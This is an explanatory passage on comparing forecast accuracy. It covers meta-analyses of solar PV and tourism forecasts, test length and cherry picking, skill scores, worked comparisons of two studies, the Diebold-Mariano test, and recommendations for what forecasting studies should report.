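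Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in errors explained by the regression, with a penalty for extra variables. Nguyen and Müsgens take its rise from 0.15 to 0.35 when shorter tests are excluded as support for long tests. Most of the rise comes from a fall in noise. The R² values and residual standard errors imply that the total variance of the errors fell from about 95 to 52, with the unexplained part falling from 81 to 33 and the explained part rising only from 15 to 18. One would expect less noise after removing tests with a large sampling error, although papers with long tests may also differ from the others in other ways.

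Pooling the measures could also create false effects. If papers with short tests divided errors by capacity more often than papers with long tests, the effect of the denominator would appear in the regression as an effect of test length. Nguyen and Müsgens partly address this by also plotting the most common measures separately.

### Why one-day tests had low errors

Some papers tested their models on a single day, and these tests had an average error of 2.7%, compared with about 10% for longer ones. Nguyen and Müsgens see this as a sign of possible "cherry picking", in which researchers report the days when their model did best. The days could also have been easy to forecast for another reason, such as a short trial in a sunny season. Solargis, which sells solar data and forecasts, lists seasonal weather among the main influences on accuracy.

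A short test does not by itself lower the average MAE. Suppose 80% of days at a site are clear and every error on those days is exactly 3% of capacity, while the other 20% are cloudy and every error is exactly 15%.

| Test | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---:|---:|
| A whole year | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| One random day, averaged over many such tests | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| One clear day | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Testing on single days chosen at random leaves the average MAE unchanged and lowers the average RMSE by a quarter. In an earlier conference version of the study, Nguyen and Müsgens reported a much larger gap, with MAE and RMSE as a percentage of capacity 5 to 10 times higher in longer tests than in one-day tests. The gap also appeared within each group of models and each range of horizons. Either the one-day tests covered unusually easy days, or the papers that used them differed in some other way, such as location,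 which the regression does not include.

It is harder to tell why the days were easy, because a researcher can get a low error either by trying ten days and reporting the best one or by picking a clear day in advance to illustrate the model. Forecasts from the same model for the surrounding days would help to distinguish these cases by showing how the reported day compares with the rest. Whatever the reason, the error on one day is a poor guide to the error over a year of operation.

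Some of the values are too low for even a clear day to explain convincingly. As a percentage of average output, RMSE averaged 0.03% in the one-day tests and was about 641 times as large in longer tests. For a plant with an average output of 1,000 kilowatts, an RMSE of 0.03% is 0.3 kilowatts. Leakage could produce such a result, as could recording a fraction of 0.03 as 0.03% instead of 3%.

Restricting the data to long tests also changed how the methods compared. In the conference version, machine-learning models had an average day-ahead RMSE of 17.5% of mean output over all tests but 35% over tests of at least a year. The advantage of combined models over single ones shrank from as much as 72% to between 9% and 24%. But the long tests come from different papers, so these figures do not show how one model's error would change if it were tested for longer.

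The journal version, *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2022), keeps the finding of possible cherry picking and the advice to use a test period of at least a year. Its abstract does not repeat the averages of 2.7% and 10% or the R² values, so those figures belong to the 2021 version. Nguyen and Müsgens (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, report that the journal version draws on 69 papers, up from 66.

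The results for data-processing techniques were less stable. The journal abstract lists the clear-sky index, which expresses output relative to a cloudless sky, among the most effective techniques, but in the 2021 regression, models that used this index had errors 3.2 points higher than comparable models without it.

### Skill scores from 188 papers

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. For their second meta-analysis, Nguyen and Müsgens collected skill scores, which compare each method's RMSE with that of a reference forecast. They read 320 papers in full and kept 188, which supplied 4,687 scores for forecasts of solar radiation or PV output. They dropped 96 papers that did not report a skill score based on RMSE and one of three common references, 22 that did not give enough information, and 14 that used time steps longer than an hour.

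The simplest of the three references is plain persistence, the naive forecast. Smart persistence assumes that the clearness of the sky stays the same but adjusts for the position of the sun. The third reference is a weighted average of smart persistence and climatology, where climatology is the average value over the whole sample.

A skill score depends on the reference forecast. Suppose a plant produces 40 megawatts at 9 a.m. under a clear sky and would produce 80 at noon if the sky stayed clear, but clouds reduce the actual noon output to 72. Plain persistence forecasts 40 and misses by 32, while smart persistence forecasts 80 and misses by 8. A method that misses by 6 has a skill score of 81% against plain persistence but 25% against smart persistence.

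The table shows estimated differences in skill score, in percentage points, from separate regressions for three ranges of horizons.

| | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 6 hours | Over 6 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain persistence instead of the blend | +15.9 | +51.5 | +10.7 |
| Smart persistence instead of the blend | +10.7 | +27.3 | +9.0 |
| An extra 365 days of test data | −4.0 | −2.9 | +6.6 |
| Equatorial instead of temperate climate | +5.0 | +6.6 | +6.0 |
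| Polar instead of temperate climate | −19.9 | No estimate | −8.4 |

For forecasts 1 to 6 hours ahead, skill scores were about 52 points higher when the reference was plain persistence than when it was the blend. For a method that scores 20% against the blend, a 52-point increase means that plain persistence has about 2.9 times the blend's RMSE. The increase cannot be the same for every method, because a skill score cannot exceed 100%, so a method that scores 60% against the blend could gain at most 40 points. The estimate also compares different papers, most of which did not score the same forecasts against all three references. It therefore indicates roughly how large the problem is, but subtracting 52 points from a published score would not reliably correct it.

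Longer tests were associated with lower skill for horizons of up to 6 hours but with higher skill for day-ahead forecasts. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that the reference forecasts do especially badly in long tests at long horizons. Clear weather in short tests could also explain the day-ahead result. During a run of clear days, yesterday's output is an excellent forecast of today's, so even a very accurate method can improve on it only slightly. Short tests on clear days would then have low errors and low skill scores, and skill would rise as longer tests included more cloudy days.

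Errors and skill scores can both rise with the horizon, although a higher error is worse and a higher skill score is better. In the 2021 analysis, errors were higher for day-ahead forecasts than for forecasts up to an hour ahead. In the skill-score analysis, scores rose by 0.33 points with each extra minute, for horizons of up to an hour. Forecasting gets harder as the horizon grows, but skill scores can still rise because persistence gets worse faster than the other methods do.

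Skill scores did not remove the effect of climate either. Except in polar regions, scores tended to be higher outside the temperate zone. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that equatorial weather is harder to forecast and that this raises the reference method's errors more than those of better methods. After extending the database to 5,823 values from 500 full-text papers, they repeated in the abstract of *Forecasting Solar PV* (2025) that skill scores do not fully correct for climate and geography, and again recommended at least a year of test data.

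The first database contains about 17 values per paper and the second about 25. Results from one paper usually share a site, a test period and a team of researchers, so they are not independent. Ordinary regression assumes they are, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Much of the variation also remains unexplained, with an adjusted R² of 0.51 for horizons of 1 to 6 hours, 0.44 for longer ones and only 0.20 for horizons of up to an hour.

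### Tourism forecasts

*A meta-analysis of international tourism demand forecasting and implications for practice* (Peng, Song and Crouch, 2014) combined 65 studies published between 1980 and 2011. Forecast accuracy varied significantly with the modelling method, the tourists' origin and destination, the period, the frequency of the data, the sample size, and the number of variables and how researchers measured them. A study of monthly arrivals in one country may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate the same method would be for annual arrivals in another.

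Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Ex Ante Tourism Forecasting Assessment*, avoided some of these differences, including those in reporting, by using forecasts from one organisation, the Pacific Asia Travel Association. The association publishes new forecasts every year, and the study covered those from 2013 to 2017 for 765 pairs of origins and destinations. The association made its forecasts before the tourists travelled, so it could not choose a favourable test period after seeing the results. Some series were still harder to forecast than others, because errors depended on the origin and destination, and on how much tourism demand and national income varied.

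### Two studies with different errors

Suppose two studies forecast monthly sales. Study A uses a 20-year series and reports an RMSE of 0.3 on standardised, seasonally adjusted data. Study B uses a 5-year series and reports an RMSE of 12 units and a MAPE of 4% on the original data. Neither study gives its forecast horizon or test dates.

Multiplying study A's RMSE by the standard deviation used to standardise the data gives the RMSE in units. A standard deviation of 20 units gives an RMSE of 6 units, 40 gives 12, the same as study B's, and 120 gives 36. Without the standard deviation, a reader cannot tell which study has the lower error in units.

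The result is still an error on seasonally adjusted sales. If study A subtracted a known seasonal effect from each month, the RMSE for the original sales is the same. If it divided by seasonal factors, recovering the errors on the original sales requires multiplying each error by the factor for its month. With factors between 0.5 and 1.5, an RMSE of 12 on the adjusted sales could correspond to an RMSE of 6 to 18 units on the original sales, depending on which months had the large errors. If study A estimated the seasonal pattern from the whole series, leakage may also have lowered its error.

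Conversely, study B's RMSE can be standardised by dividing it by the standard deviation of its own series. Suppose the original series has a standard deviation of 50 units and its seasonal pattern has a standard deviation of 30. If the pattern is uncorrelated with the other movements, the seasonally adjusted series has a standard deviation of √(50² − 30²) = 40. The same RMSE is then 0.24 when divided by the original standard deviation and 0.30 when divided by the adjusted one.

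Series of different lengths are harder to compare this way, because a trend gives a longer series a larger standard deviation. If sales rise steadily by 1 unit a month, with little other variation, an RMSE of 12 is 0.17 standard deviations over 20 years but 0.69 over 5 years.

Study A's RMSE cannot be converted into a MAPE without the individual errors and actual values. Study B's RMSE of 12 and MAPE of 4% together show that sales were 300 units or less in at least one test month. MAE cannot exceed RMSE, so it is at most 12, and if sales had been above 300 units in every month, MAPE would have been below 12/300, or 4%. If sales were steady and the errors were normal with a mean of zero, MAE would be about 9.6 and sales about 240 units a month.

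The table lists the most useful missing figures.

| Missing information | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Study A's standard deviation | Convert its RMSE into units |
| Its seasonal method and factors | Estimate or limit the error on the original sales |
| The horizons in both studies | Check whether the forecasting tasks are similar |
| The test dates and number of forecasts | Estimate the sampling error and look for unusual periods |
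| The naive forecast's errors in both tests | Calculate skill scores |
| Every forecast and actual value | Calculate any of the measures for both studies |

Skill scores would help, but they would not establish which method is better. Suppose study A reports a skill score of 25% relative to a naive forecast with an RMSE of 0.4, and study B reports 40% relative to a seasonal naive forecast with an RMSE of 20. Study B's method improves more on its reference, but the references differ, and one series may have more predictable patterns than the other.

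### What a rerun can settle

Even with all the missing figures, the two studies tell a reader only how each method did on its own series. To find out which method is better, a researcher has to run both on the same data. Suppose study A's standard deviation was 40 and its seasonal adjustment did not change the errors, so that both published results are 12 units. A rerun might produce these RMSEs:

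| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study A's series | 12 | 15 |
| Study B's series | 9 | 12 |

Method A is better on both series, even though the published errors were both 12. If the 15 and the 9 were swapped, method B would be better on both, and the published errors would stay the same. Method A could also be more accurate on the 20-year series and less accurate on the 5-year one because it needs more training data. Readers can't tell these cases apart by converting the published figures.

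In a fair rerun, both methods use the same forecast origins, horizons and information. Each method can keep its own way of preparing the data, because that is part of the method, but the researcher must fit every adjustment without using values from after the forecast origin. The researcher converts both sets of forecasts back to the original units before scoring them. To see how a short history affects the methods, the researcher can run both again with only the last five years of study A's training data.

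When a full rerun is impossible, the two methods can be compared indirectly through a third method that both studies tested. Suppose both studies tested the same exponential smoothing model, and method A's RMSE was 90% of that model's in one study, while method B's was 80% in the other. Dividing 0.8 by 0.9 gives about 0.89, which suggests that method B's RMSE would be about 11% lower than method A's. This works only if each method's advantage over exponential smoothing would be the same on the other study's series, and the solar and tourism results give reason to doubt that.

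### The Diebold-Mariano test

A rerun produces pairs of errors, one from each method for the same month. The Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, uses these pairs to check whether chance could easily explain the difference in average error. Write aₜ and bₜ for the two methods' errors in month t. If the measure is MAE, the difference in loss is:

dₜ = |aₜ| − |bₜ|

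For squared error, the difference is aₜ² − bₜ² instead. The test divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = average of dₜ / √(V/n)

For forecasts one step ahead, V is the variance of the differences. At a horizon of h steps, neighbouring differences are usually correlated, so the standard version adds their covariances:

V = g₀ + 2(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₕ₋₁)

Here g₀ is the variance of the differences and gₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. In a long test, a DM below −1.96 or above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. These limits come from the standard normal distribution.

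Suppose two methods make one-month-ahead forecasts for a year, with these absolute errors:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Method A | 4 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| Method B | 6 | 12 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| Difference | −2 | −3 | 1 | −4 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 1 | −2 |

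Method A has an MAE of 8.0 and method B 9.5, so the average difference is −1.5. The variance of the differences is 3.25, which gives a standard error of √(3.25/12) = 0.52 and a DM of −2.9. With only 12 months, the normal distribution is a rough approximation. With a correction that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997, DM is −2.8 and the limit, which comes from a t distribution, is 2.2, so the difference is still significant.

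The pairing makes this possible, because both methods had large errors in months 4, 10 and 12 and small ones in months 5 and 11, and most of this shared variation cancels out. If the same errors had come from unrelated series, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.95 instead of 0.52, and the difference of 1.5 would be only 0.8 standard errors from zero. The test therefore does not apply to studies A and B as published, even if both released their individual errors, because those errors belong to different sales.

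Longer horizons weaken the evidence. If the same differences came from three-month-ahead forecasts, with correlations of 0.5 between neighbouring months and 0.25 between months two apart, V would be 2.5 times as large. DM would shrink to −1.8 before the correction for short tests and −1.4 after it. In a short test with a long horizon, the estimate of V can be very poor. It can even be negative, and the formula then gives no result.

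The test also assumes that the differences behave similarly throughout the test period. If method A is better in calm months and method B is better in a crisis, the average difference depends on how many crisis months the period contains. A significant result from a calm year is therefore weak evidence about which method will be better in the next crisis.

The DM test can also be unreliable when one method is a special case of the other, such as a regression with and without an extra predictor. If the predictor is useless, the two fitted models make nearly the same forecasts once the training set is large. The differences and their variance then both shrink towards zero, so the DM statistic may not follow a normal distribution. Researchers need a modified test for such comparisons.

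Testing many methods produces false positives by chance. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests between equally accurate methods at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Pooling many series can also mislead. A test with 1,000 products over 12 months has 12,000 pairs of errors, but a recession or a holiday can affect every product in the same month, so the pairs contain much less information than 12,000 independent pairs would.

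One method can be better than another even when the difference between them is not significant, because the test may be too short to detect a real improvement. Hewamalage and colleagues note that on series close to a random walk, complex methods often improve on the naive forecast by only a small percentage. A year of monthly data is rarely enough to confirm such an improvement. In a very long test, even a difference too small to affect any decision can be significant, so a study should report the size of the difference in useful units alongside the test result.

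### What a study should report

The papers that Nguyen and Müsgens had to exclude show which details are often missing. Some did not say whether they made hourly or daily forecasts, and others gave no horizon or did not explain how they had separated the training and test data. To make its errors usable by others, a study should report:

- **Data:** the series, its units, frequency and dates, the release of any revised data, and how the study treats zeros, missing values and outliers.
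- **Adjustments:** every transformation before modelling, the means, standard deviations and seasonal factors it used, the data they came from, and whether the errors are in original or adjusted units.
- **Test design:** the forecast origins, horizons, training windows and refitting schedule, the number of test forecasts, and when and why the researchers chose the split.
- **Forecasts:** whether each method aims at the mean or the median, the loss it was trained on, and what happened when it failed to produce a forecast.
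- **Scores:** the exact formulas and denominators, the way errors were averaged over series, and separate results for each horizon.
- **References:** the errors of the naive and, for seasonal data, the seasonal naive forecast on the same test values.

RMSE and MAE in original units are a sensible minimum for a single series, because readers can rescale them later. For solar forecasts, Nguyen and Müsgens also recommend a skill score based on RMSE, with a blend of smart persistence and climatology as the reference. They chose the blend because it is more accurate than either form of persistence and so harder to beat. They also propose a shared benchmark with fixed formulas, initially at least two open datasets, and a public ranking. This would remove most of the differences that their regressions try to correct.

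Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that test a handful of arbitrarily chosen series and offer plots of the forecasts as proof that a method works. A file of all the forecasts would be more useful. Each row needs only the series, the forecast origin, the target date, the forecast and the actual value. With 24 origins and 12 horizons, the file would have 288 rows per method for each series. Other researchers could then calculate any of the measures, add a reference forecast, or compare their own method on the same dates with a Diebold-Mariano test. They would also need the code and the dates of all training data to check for leakage.
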